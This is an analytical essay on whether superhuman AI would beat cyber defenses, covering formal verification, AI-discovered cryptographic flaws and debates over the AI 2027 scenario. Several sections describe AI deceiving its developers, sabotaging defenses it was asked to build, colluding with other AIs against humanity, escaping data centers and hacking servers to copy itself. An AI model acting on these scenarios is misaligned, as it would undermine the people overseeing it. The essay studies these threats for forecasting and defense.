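The best argument for the weaker universal claim is that every proof about a real computer rests on assumptions, and an attacker needs only one of them to be false. Buterin accepted much of this in a May 2026 essay supporting AI-assisted verification. According to MyToken, he warned that developers may prove only part of a system, forget a property that matters or write the wrong specification, and that an attacker may get around correct software through the hardware.

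Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

Hardware can undermine a proof even when the software has no mistakes. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a way to infer secret data from the traces a processor leaves when it predicts which instructions will come next. A proof that treats the processor as an ideal machine doesn't cover such leaks.

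A verified kernel will also accept commands from anyone who has the administrator's password, including someone who got it by deception. An attacker can sometimes create a flaw instead of finding one. A volunteer spent more than two years earning the trust of a small software project, XZ Utils, and hid a back door in it, which an engineer discovered in 2024. This is an exception to the rule that intelligence doesn't put flaws in a system. An AI that could deceive suppliers and maintainers well enough could add flaws to software that had none.

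Thane Ruthenis takes the argument furthest in a comment in the thread that Kokotajlo started. He considered whether people could make a deal with a superintelligence if it gave them mathematically verifiable tools for enforcing the deal. He thought the AI would design the tools to exploit bugs in the proof-checking software, or to make people misunderstand what the tools did.

This is a serious objection to accepting verified code from a hostile AI. It has less force when the defenders, or an AI they have good reason to trust, wrote the code and the proof. The hostile AI then can't choose what the checker reads, and a bug in the checker helps it only if the proof happens to contain an error that the bug causes the checker to miss. The defenders can reduce that risk further by running the proof through several checkers written by different people.

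All this makes it unlikely that anyone could prove a whole organization secure, including its staff and suppliers. But it doesn't show that every system has a usable weakness, because an assumption can fail without giving the attacker what it wants. A processor that leaks a little data to programs running on it doesn't help an attacker who can't run one there. Engineers can also extend the proofs. Buterin points to IRIS, a project for making hardware easier to verify, and expects factories to build verification into each step of making critical chips.

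### When security rests on a conjecture

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that experts have tried and failed to solve quickly, rather than on a proof like the one-time pad's. RSA, for example, would fail if someone found a fast way to split very large numbers into their prime factors, and nobody has proved that no fast way exists.

AI can find weaknesses that experts have missed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

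The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64 would therefore cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had yet deployed it.

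In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026) describes one as a way around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

Neither result shows that other schemes are weak. HAWK was new, and an attack on it doesn't break schemes that rest on a different mathematical problem. RSA with 1024-bit keys was already obsolete, and NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with such keys by the end of 2013. By NIST's estimates, a 2048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work to break. The one-time pad doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem, so no discovery about factoring or any other such problem can affect it.

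The HAWK result weakens a common argument for trusting a scheme, which is that good cryptographers have studied it for years without breaking it. Whether a scheme survives such study depends on the reviewers' skill as well as the scheme's strength. In sixty hours, a model found an attack that two years of review had missed, so a pessimist can reasonably expect a far more capable AI to break some schemes that today's experts trust. An optimist can point out that the attack was found before anyone relied on HAWK, which is the purpose of reviewing a candidate.

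### Which parts depend on AI

The table sorts the protections in this section by what an attacker would gain from greater intelligence.

| Protection | What it rests on | What greater intelligence could gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | A proof, if the key is random, secret and used once | Nothing about the message's content |
| Verified kernel | A proof, if the specification and the hardware are right | A false assumption, if there is one |
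| RSA and similar schemes | The failure of experts to find a fast attack | Possibly a fast attack |
| Heavily audited code such as curl | The failure of many searches to find a severe flaw | Flaws that the searches missed |
| Passwords and trusted staff | People's judgment | Better deception |

Two parts of premise 3 do not depend on beliefs about AI. First, a sound mathematical proof stays sound however capable AI becomes, so a belief in superintelligence does not imply that every system can be broken. Second, most deployed code is unverified and has flaws, which people knew long before AI could help find them.

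The lower rows of the table do depend on such beliefs. Someone who expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human experts can reasonably trust RSA with long keys, and perhaps curl. Someone who expects AI to far surpass any human has less reason to trust either, because the evidence that they are secure comes partly from what people and present-day AI have failed to find.

The amount of verified code also depends on AI, but here greater capability helps the optimist. Spending half a working day on each line is prohibitive for human experts, but an AI might need very few resources to do the same work. Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, and some companies have started using it for this purpose. Bankless (2026) reports that several projects are applying AI-assisted verification to the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Category Labs' *AI-assisted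 formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs when asked to review the company's code, but unexpectedly found them when asked to prove the code correct.

A belief in superhuman AI therefore gives reasons both for and against premise 3. The same AI that could find every flaw in an old system could write a new system with hardly any, and write the proof as well. Someone who thinks premise 3 is more probable because the attacker will be brilliant should also consider that the same kind of AI may have written the target's code. Premise 4 covers whether owners would install secure systems before they needed them.

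Even widespread security may not stop an attacker that can choose its target. Suppose that nine data centers in ten are unbreakable, and that each one's security is independent of the others'. An AI that needs the contents of one particular data center has a 10% chance that its target has a usable flaw. An AI that only needs computing power, and can pick any of 100 data centers, is practically certain to find at least one with a flaw. For the second AI's chance to fall to 10%, about 99.9% of the data centers would have to be unbreakable.

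## What happens when defenders also have superhuman AI

Premise 4 is that defenders will not remove the flaws in time. An AI skilled enough to find every flaw in a system could also fix them, so the premise depends on who has such an AI, when they get it, and whether they can trust it.

### Buterin's symmetry argument

Buterin was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do AI research, and each model helps build the next. By September 2027, a model called Agent-4 is superhuman at AI research and is secretly working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, the successor wins the US government's trust, and in 2030 the AI then in control kills almost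 everyone with biological weapons. In a second ending, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model that people can monitor, and humanity survives.

Buterin objected that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029. He asked what would happen if both sides had the new abilities. His argument has four steps when applied to computer security.

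1. The story ends with superintelligence on a vast scale. Buterin's figure is 100 million copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person.
2. Either AI on that scale can produce critical software with no flaw that would let an attacker take full control, or it can't.
3. If it can, defenders who have such AI can remove the attacker's way in before they release the software.
4. If it can't, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes, and people should doubt its other feats too.

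Labor would not be the obstacle. The workforce in step 1 could do as much thinking as 240 billion people. Verifying Windows XP would take 90,000 person-years. If each copy were as good as one of the engineers who verified the seL4 kernel, and the work divided perfectly, the workforce could finish in about twelve seconds. A workforce a thousandth of that size would need a little over three hours.

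Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install defenses such as air filters and sensors in people's buildings. Updating a hospital's old software should be easier than either task.

### What the argument refutes

The argument refutes the combined belief that superintelligence can do almost anything and that nobody who has it can secure a critical system. It applies to anyone whose only reason for expecting an AI's hacking to succeed is the AI's general capability.

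The claim that attackers with far better AI than defenders would defeat cyber defenses still holds. Buterin accepts that a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of bugs if only the attacker had it. He also calls defense unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Step 4 is weaker than step 3. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a programmer writing critical software has to avoid them all, so an AI could be a superb attacker and still fail to write flawless software. That failure might only show that perfection is hard. Step 4 is strongest for small critical programs, since human engineers have already proved one correct, and an AI workforce that couldn't match them would hardly be superintelligent. The step is weaker for a whole hospital, where staff, suppliers and hardware can all let an attacker in.

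### Who would have the second-best AI

Kokotajlo conceded to Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular takeover strategy, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare fast enough. But he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading AI companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. Almost all advanced AI then belongs to OpenBrain and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent. If their AIs make a deal, the rest of the world has no comparable AI to defend it.

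A surviving rival might also be too far behind. Kokotajlo had doubts about a six-month lead, and he also expected that making an AI trustworthy would alone set a company back by more than three months. If so, the companies with trustworthy AI would tend to be the ones that had fallen behind.

Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff, replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. He concluded that people should be happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He also saw this as a reason not to merge all AI projects.

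Davidson's answer is more convincing about takeover than about hacking, because hacking doesn't require factories. Current models can complete a simulated break-in within hours, so an AI six months ahead could get into many systems before its rivals caught up. Turning that access into control of the world might still take years.

Kokotajlo could give up the belief that AI will defeat cyber defenses and still expect humanity to lose. He argued that even if France's power grid and computer networks could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat a huge robot army built in the United States and China.

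Buterin argues that opposing openly released models becomes riskier if safety depends on a balance of power, and Kokotajlo agrees. Both also think defenders will do better if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive.

### What a lead is worth

*AI 2027* begins with rival companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. How much that lead matters depends on how much AI improves in those months. For each stage of the story, *AI 2027* gives a multiplier for how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than with humans alone. Multiplying a lead by this number gives the time humans alone would need to make the same progress.

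| Stage in the scenario | Multiplier | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1 | 2 months | 6 months |
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | about 4 years | 12.5 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 42 years | 125 years |

When OpenBrain's committee votes on Agent-4, DeepCent is two months behind, which at that stage equals about four years of human research. The multipliers are forecasts and cover only progress in algorithms. AI also improves because companies use more computing power, so in the scenario a fourfold speedup in algorithms roughly doubles the overall rate of progress. Still, the table shows why someone who expects a fast takeoff worries about a lead that would seem trivial to someone who expects a slow one.

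A lead in AI can help either side. Suppose each side finds a flaw as soon as its AI is good enough, attackers can use it immediately, and owners need two months to install a patch. If the two sides' AI is equally good, attackers can use the flaw for two months. Each month that the attacker's AI is ahead adds a month to that time, and each month that the defender's AI is ahead removes one. A six-month lead for attackers therefore gives them eight months to use the flaw, while a six-month lead for defenders lets owners patch it before attackers find it. Anthropic's program to secure critical software is an attempt to use a lead to patch flaws before attackers find them.

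The speed of AI progress affects how many flaws are unpatched at once. If AI improves slowly, a model six months ahead finds few flaws that other models miss. If AI improves very fast, a model with the same lead might find thousands, and owners who take two months to patch could still be fixing flaws found by a model that is already obsolete.

### Defenses built by an untrustworthy AI

Defenders might have superhuman AI and still be unable to rely on it. Demski pointed out that in the scenario all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs belong to a single coalition. If some defense would block a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He added that hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

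Davidson thought an AI that held back its best ideas would risk getting caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts list their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. He said outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a concentration of power, and quite possibly OpenAI would be doing none of them. People don't take this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what OpenAI ought to be doing. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company united in distrust of its AI would be different, but said he had imagined leaders who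 trusted it. By the end, they were disagreeing about whether managers would suspect the AI and were no longer discussing computer security.

*AI 2027* describes a version of this problem in network security. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of defending its own network. Some copies watch for suspicious traffic, some attack the network to find its flaws, and others patch those flaws. Agent-4 is the best hacker in the world and it works for the defender, as Buterin would want, but OpenBrain can't trust it.

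Attackers don't always succeed in the story, either. China steals an earlier model with help from spies inside OpenBrain. But when the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, they do no serious immediate damage, because China has cut the data center off from outside networks. According to a note in the scenario, a hostile AI is unlikely to escape from its data center, since the escape would probably be noticed and do it more harm than good. The AI wins mainly by persuading people to give it more power.

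### Defenses that arrive late

Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, joined the thread to question the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not stopped laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defenses against the next disaster.

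Davidson didn't respond to this objection. The evidence from cybersecurity since then is mixed. Mozilla used AI to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone had deployed it. But by Shostack's count, very few of the flaws found through Anthropic's program had led to published advisories. A browser maker can search its own code and send a fix to its users, while a hospital with old software has to wait for a vendor's patch and then find someone to install it. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger for hospitals than for browsers. Its strength also depends on how quickly AI improves, because defenses that arrive two years late may still be in time if progress is slow.

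### Several superintelligences

If many companies had superhuman AI, one company's AI could defend against another's. Finnveden doubted that this would be enough, because he expected that if the superintelligences were all misaligned, they would be willing and able to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

Davidson asked why AIs would cooperate with each other instead of with people. A single AI that sided with humans could expose all the rest. Humans can also back their promises with laws and courts. AIs plotting to seize power would already be lying and breaking the law, so other AIs would have less reason to trust them. Davidson compared the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win.

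Finnveden favored offering such deals but thought there was a less than even chance that people would make a credible enough offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. He also thought that once AIs were capable enough, people would probably be unable to judge which ones were telling the truth. Davidson came to agree that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might not be. But he noted that a few people could make an offer without the rest of humanity, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a small share of the world's resources.

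### Premises about AI, not about attack

Each reply to Buterin adds a premise to the assumption that AI will be superhuman.

| Reply | Added premise | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on mergers | A few companies hold nearly all advanced AI | Distribution |
| Kokotajlo on the lead | The defenders' AI is months behind during a fast takeoff | Takeoff |
| Kokotajlo and Demski on sabotage | The AI that builds the defenses is misaligned, and people trust it | Alignment |
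| Yudkowsky on late defenses | People build and install defenses more slowly than AI improves | Takeoff and distribution |
| Finnveden on collusion | All the leading AIs are misaligned and can make deals with each other | Alignment |

None of these premises implies that breaking into a computer is easier than protecting it. If the people defending the world's important systems instead had a trustworthy AI with the six-month lead, and it had started work early, then by the same reasoning the defenders should win.

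Kokotajlo said that offense generally beats defense, but he was explaining why he favored international control of AI development, which he thought could work despite offense's advantage. He came closest to a structural argument when he made a comparison with murder. He said society catches murderers instead of giving everyone body armor because armor for everyone isn't feasible. He didn't apply this to software, where copying a patch takes almost no effort, and he recommended judging each case separately.

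### Reasons attackers might win on equal terms

Some writers argue that attackers would have an advantage even against equally capable AI. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) considered a hostile AI facing a trustworthy one, both powerful enough to take over the world. The hostile AI could spread to any server it could hack and hire people with stolen money, while the defending AI would have to obey the law. The hostile AI would also need to win in only one field, if winning there was enough for a takeover. Otto and SammyDMartin rated cybersecurity moderately favorable to offense at present but concluded that the overall balance was uncertain, partly because a defending AI could have money, public trust and help from the authorities.

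Cost could favor attackers too. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) noted that the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000 and a company uses 1,000 programs. An attacker can search one program for $10,000, but the company would have to pay $10 million to search them all. This supports the parity claim because it applies even when both sides have the same model. But defenders can share the cost. If 5,000 companies use the same programs and split the bill, each pays $2,000. Sharing doesn't help with code that only one company uses, or with mistakes in how a company set up its own network. Withers concluded that neither side is predetermined to have the advantage.

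In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University reviewed 18 arguments about whether AI favors attackers or defenders, nine for each side. He asked how each argument would change as AI improved through four levels: today's fallible assistants, AI reliable enough to work alone, AI equal to the best human experts, and AI limited only by mathematics and physics.

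If expert-level AI became widely available, a small company could protect itself as well as a large one does now, and might even become the harder target because it has fewer systems to attack. Defenders can also run the largest models on their own computers. An attacker inside someone else's network has to either get by on a little computing power there or send data out, and even a little use could reveal the intrusion, as could sending data. Even the most capable AI couldn't copy data faster than the network connection allows.

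Other factors would help attackers. Defenders have to keep their systems running, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Attackers can tolerate more failures, though a failed attempt may reveal their methods. Defenders also need their organization's approval to buy new tools or shut down a machine, so faster AI helps attackers more when approvals are the slowest step.

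One of Lohn's examples shows how an attacker might win even with the weaker AI. The defender finds and fixes a million ways in, and the attacker finds only a thousand. If any of that thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker can get in. Suppose the two searches are independent and the defender has missed one way in out of every thousand. The attacker then has a 63% chance of finding one that still works. But if the better AI finds everything the weaker one does, none of the attacker's thousand will work. As in the example with 20 flaws, the outcome depends heavily on whether both sides find the same ones.

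Lohn called it "not a foregone conclusion" that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. He acknowledged the common view that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time, which would lead to that result. But he argued that this view assumes there will always be new flaws to discover, and that defenders with AI might find and fix most of them. He judged the subject too varied for a single answer about which side AI would help. These are informed judgments, which he described as preliminary.

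### A contest between copies of the same model

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested something close to the parity claim in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. In each match, each of two teams received an identical machine with security flaws and had 15 minutes to attack the other team's machine while protecting its own. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent was given only its target's address.

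| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both, with no break-in by the other team | 7 | 15.2% |

In a study by Balassone and colleagues, teams patched a flaw almost twice as often as they broke in, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0193). But agents often damaged their own machines while fixing them, for instance by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. When the researchers counted only the teams that had also kept every service running, the defenders' rate fell slightly below the attackers', and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.81). It was also not significant under the strictest definition of a successful defense (p = 0.21). This fits Lohn's point that the need for reliability holds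 defenders back.

The two rates don't measure how often defenders kept attackers out, because a defender can patch one flaw while the attacker gets in through another. In the match-by-match results, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. Patching didn't go along with fewer break-ins, so the 54.3% is a poor measure of successful defense. Patching may still have helped, because some break-ins may have happened before the patch, and machines with obvious flaws are easier both to patch and to break into.

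The study is weak evidence for or against the parity claim. With only 46 results, even a fairly large advantage could have gone undetected. Fifteen minutes is short for an attack with several stages, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People had to step in to guide the agents. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software running the agents, though both sides used that software. Claude Sonnet 4 was far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the result might not hold for them, let alone for a superhuman AI.

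### What the belief depends on

Nobody has shown that attackers would usually win if both sides had equal AI and equal resources. A pessimist can infer successful hacking from superhuman AI without assuming that they would, but must doubt that defenders will have a trustworthy AI, nearly as good as the attacker's, working on the important systems in time. The inference therefore depends on AI's general capability and on judgments about the attacker's lead, AI alignment and how AI is distributed.

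Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both take superhuman AI for granted. They agree that the probability that it could break into any system it needed to is 0.95 if the defenders lack such an AI and 0.3 if they have one. The pessimist gives each of the three conditions a probability of 0.6, assuming the ones before it hold, so the probability that all three hold is 0.22. The optimist gives each of them 0.9, which makes that probability 0.73. The pessimist's P(H|G) is then 0.81 and the optimist's is 0.48, although they agree on both break-in probabilities.

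Suppose new research convinces both of them that well-equipped defenders are safer than they thought, and the 0.3 falls to 0.1. The optimist's probability drops from 0.48 to 0.33, but the pessimist's only from 0.81 to 0.77, because the pessimist doesn't expect the defenders to be well equipped. If the pessimist instead came to share the optimist's view of the lead, alignment and distribution, the pessimist's probability would fall from 0.81 to 0.48 without any new evidence about computer security.

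## People who hold one belief without the other

If pessimists expected AI to defeat cyber defenses only because they expected superhuman AI, then people who doubt superhuman AI, or whose arguments don't depend on it, would seldom be alarmed about hacking, while people who expect it nearly always would be. Published forecasts allow a rough check of both predictions.

Looking for people who hold one belief without the other is a rough check, partly because many writers on computer security don't discuss superintelligence, which doesn't mean they reject the idea. Many also expect attackers to do well for a few years and defenders after that, so a forecast that attackers will prevail is hard to interpret without a date.

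### Alarm about hacking without superintelligence

Bruce Schneier's warnings about AI hacking don't rely on superintelligence. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued that attackers had long had the advantage over defenders, and that AI agents could tip the balance completely. They said an agent needs to excel in only one of four respects to be useful to an attacker: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Their evidence came from AI that existed in 2025. For example, the company XBOW had used AI to submit more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months, which put it first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where hackers report flaws.

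By July 2026, Schneier thought most AI models could carry out attacks automatically, including many that were not among the best. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he worries mainly about who will use them. Breaking into a network used to take skill, and people who spend years learning a profession usually absorb its ethics as well. AI lets people without that training break in. Companies can restrict their own models, but he expects this to fail in the long term because people will pass around small, unrestricted open models. The danger he describes comes from AI that almost anyone can run, while the gap claim is about one AI far ahead of everyone else's.

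Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, says the trends he describes don't require a major breakthrough in AI. He also extends "hacking" to tax codes, financial regulations and sports, and holds that people can hack any system of rules, because even the best rules are incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous. This resembles the universal claim, but he reaches it without assuming superintelligence. However, finding a loophole in a set of rules is easier than taking over a computer. A verified program's specification may be incomplete in a way that doesn't help an attacker.

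Schneier is more hopeful about the long run. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts a more dangerous and volatile world, but also a future in which developers routinely use AI to find and fix flaws, making software much more secure. The reason he gives in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* is that a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever. With Adkins and Evron, he sketched how defenders might recover, though they called the whole sketch speculation. AI would first help individual researchers, then become part of companies' daily operations, and later repair code before its release. Finally, organizations would patch the software they had bought without waiting for the vendor, although it is unclear who would be liable if a patch broke something.

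The economist Robin Hanson made a similar forecast in May 2026, in *The Coming Hackastrophe* on Overcoming Bias. He argues that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but most companies were too rushed to do it. They got away with this because finding and exploiting a hole took people a lot of work, a protection that AI removes. AI can also help patch holes, but security experts told Hanson that insecure systems are much easier to exploit than to patch. He expects that for perhaps a few years, attackers will be able to easily hack most software. In response, companies would drop features and customers would use fewer programs, while developers replaced weak software with secure designs.

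Hanson therefore accepts the existing-systems claim and rejects the universal one. He doesn't mention superintelligence in his forecast. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a single AI was unlikely to quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. That debate was about takeoff, and his hacking forecast doesn't depend on which of them was right.

Paul Krugman, also an economist, comes closer to combining alarm about hacking with doubt about superhuman AI. In *Hack Apocalypse Now* (2026), he jokes about Anthropic's warnings of human extinction and calls it silly to have expected AI to bring economic growth of 10 or 15 percent a year. Yet he sees a strong possibility that AI will make the internet as we know it unusable within months. A week before the essay, governments in Europe had taken websites offline after developers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language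 that many sites use. AI had found the flaws, which were years old. According to *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), some security experts called the month "Black October".

Krugman also expects society to adapt. Organizations would move to partly closed networks, which he compares to gated communities where visitors need permission to enter. He roughly estimates that the open internet raised GDP by about 10%, and that closing it off would eventually cost only part of that gain. He is more worried about the transition, because the travel agencies and other businesses that the internet replaced can't reappear quickly.

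Neither economist claims to be an expert on computer security. Krugman relies on Reuters' interviews with security professionals and on the technology writer Azeem Azhar, while Hanson relies on experts for his claim about patching. Their beliefs are also derived, but from what security experts say rather than from a forecast of superintelligence. They show that a person can become alarmed about hacking without such a forecast, but they add little to the experts' own evidence that the alarm is justified.

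### Slow patching and cheap attacks

This other route starts from how badly many organizations defend themselves. Murphy and Stone, who named the trailing-edge organizations, give two attacks from 2017 as examples. WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

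The second victim was Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. On March 6, the developers of Apache Struts, which Equifax used to build web applications, announced a critical flaw in it. Equifax's staff began patching immediately and finished within days, but they missed an application on an old part of the network. Attackers got in on May 13, and Equifax did not notice until July 30. They took records on about 148 million Americans. Years before, auditors had found eight deficiencies in how Equifax handled patches and recommended that it keep an accurate inventory of its machines, but Equifax had not done so.

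Neither attack needed AI, let alone a superhuman one. An inequality captures Murphy and Stone's argument that AI will expose weak organizations by making attacks cheap. A criminal attacks only if the expected return is greater than the cost:

p × V > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of bringing in $30,000, so the expected return is $3,000. The attack isn't worth making if it takes $10,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. If an AI can do the same work for $100, the company becomes a worthwhile target even though its defenses are no worse than before.

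Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers in other ways too. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as reusing the same code or working at certain hours, and an AI that writes new code around the clock would leave fewer clues. AI can also turn the published description of a flaw into a working exploit sooner, which makes a two-month delay in patching more dangerous. Murphy and Stone assume that AI will keep improving and that criminals will get models that will help them, but their arguments don't depend on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything.

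Better defensive AI might not reach these organizations. *the dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can use the same method against many weak targets, while a defense has to work with each organization's own mix of software. AI could therefore make the richest and most competent institutions safer while small companies became easier to attack.

### The vulnerability and patch figures for 2026

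Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited would have roughly doubled, from 700 or fewer in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

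Most records exist because someone found and reported a flaw, so the total does not measure break-ins, and a higher total partly shows that people are searching harder. The exploited flaws also differ in importance, since one might let attackers into thousands of companies and another into only a few.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only 4.3% of the 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because the ledger may be missing some fixes. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the ledger shows, about 4,000 would remain unfixed.

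These figures support the existing-systems claim. Software in use has thousands of flaws that today's AI can find, and the people responsible for it haven't fixed most of them. The figures also give some support to premise 4, that defenders will not remove the flaws in time, at least for defenders who still rely on people to check and install every fix.

These figures give almost no support to the universal claim. The 217 fixes show that people can remove flaws once they know about them, and the other 4,866 reports suggest that people are slow to do it. The 100,000 vulnerabilities are spread over a huge number of programs, so some programs could still have no flaws at all. A pessimist would need a different kind of evidence, such as a small, carefully built system that still had exploitable flaws after its owners had fixed everything the best available search could find.

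*Cybersecurity after Mythos* goes further and argues that the search results are evidence against an endless supply of flaws. If the supply were endless, a model as strong as Mythos Preview should have found about a thousand 27-year-old bugs in OpenBSD. It found one, along with several hundred bugs in Firefox, which is what we would expect if each remaining flaw were a little harder to find than the last. This is a fair reading, but the flaws may be getting harder to find only for current tools. AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl soon after two other tools had found none.

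### Large numbers of human-level AIs

Unlike Krugman, Holden Karnofsky is worried about AI taking over the world. But he argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that human-level AIs could win by outnumbering people, so his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence either.

He gets the numbers by comparing the computing power needed to train an AI with the amount needed to run it. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could then earn money to pay for more copies.

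Computer security matters most in the version of Karnofsky's argument where people are careful and run only a few human-level AIs. One of these might hack into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruit a few human allies, and earn the money to rent more machines. He says the concern in such a world would be any AI that could find enough security holes, and that this seems a big concern given the current state of cybersecurity. His evidence about security is thin, consisting of a footnote with a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations, and a cartoon that he admits isn't rigorous.

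The 2026 figures support him better than his footnote did. The AI in this story can take whichever servers are easiest, so the story depends on the existing-systems claim but not on the universal claim. It also depends on the AI avoiding detection, which the figures don't measure.

### Two skeptics who reconsidered

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted both beliefs in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they offered an alternative to what they call the superintelligence view and described catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discussed. On hacking, they argued that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favor, because they can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. Google, for example, had recently added language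 models to its tools for testing open-source software. They warned that making AI models useless for finding bugs could backfire, because determined attackers would train their own.

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had become much less confident about hacking. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they find it plausible that better AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defense. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence already justifies urgent action. They admit underestimating how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, but they keep their general framework and think many of its distinctive claims have held up.

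Kapoor and Narayanan say they made the mistake because they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are. They became more worried about hacking because AI could improve rapidly in one field, not because they had come to expect, as the pessimists do, that it would surpass people in nearly every field. In the two-variable model, this is like raising P(H|not-G) without changing P(G). They also criticize the AI safety community for assuming that rogue agents would bring an endless list of dangers. They prefer to identify specific risks, and consider hacking an urgent one because it has unusual properties that let agents do it autonomously.

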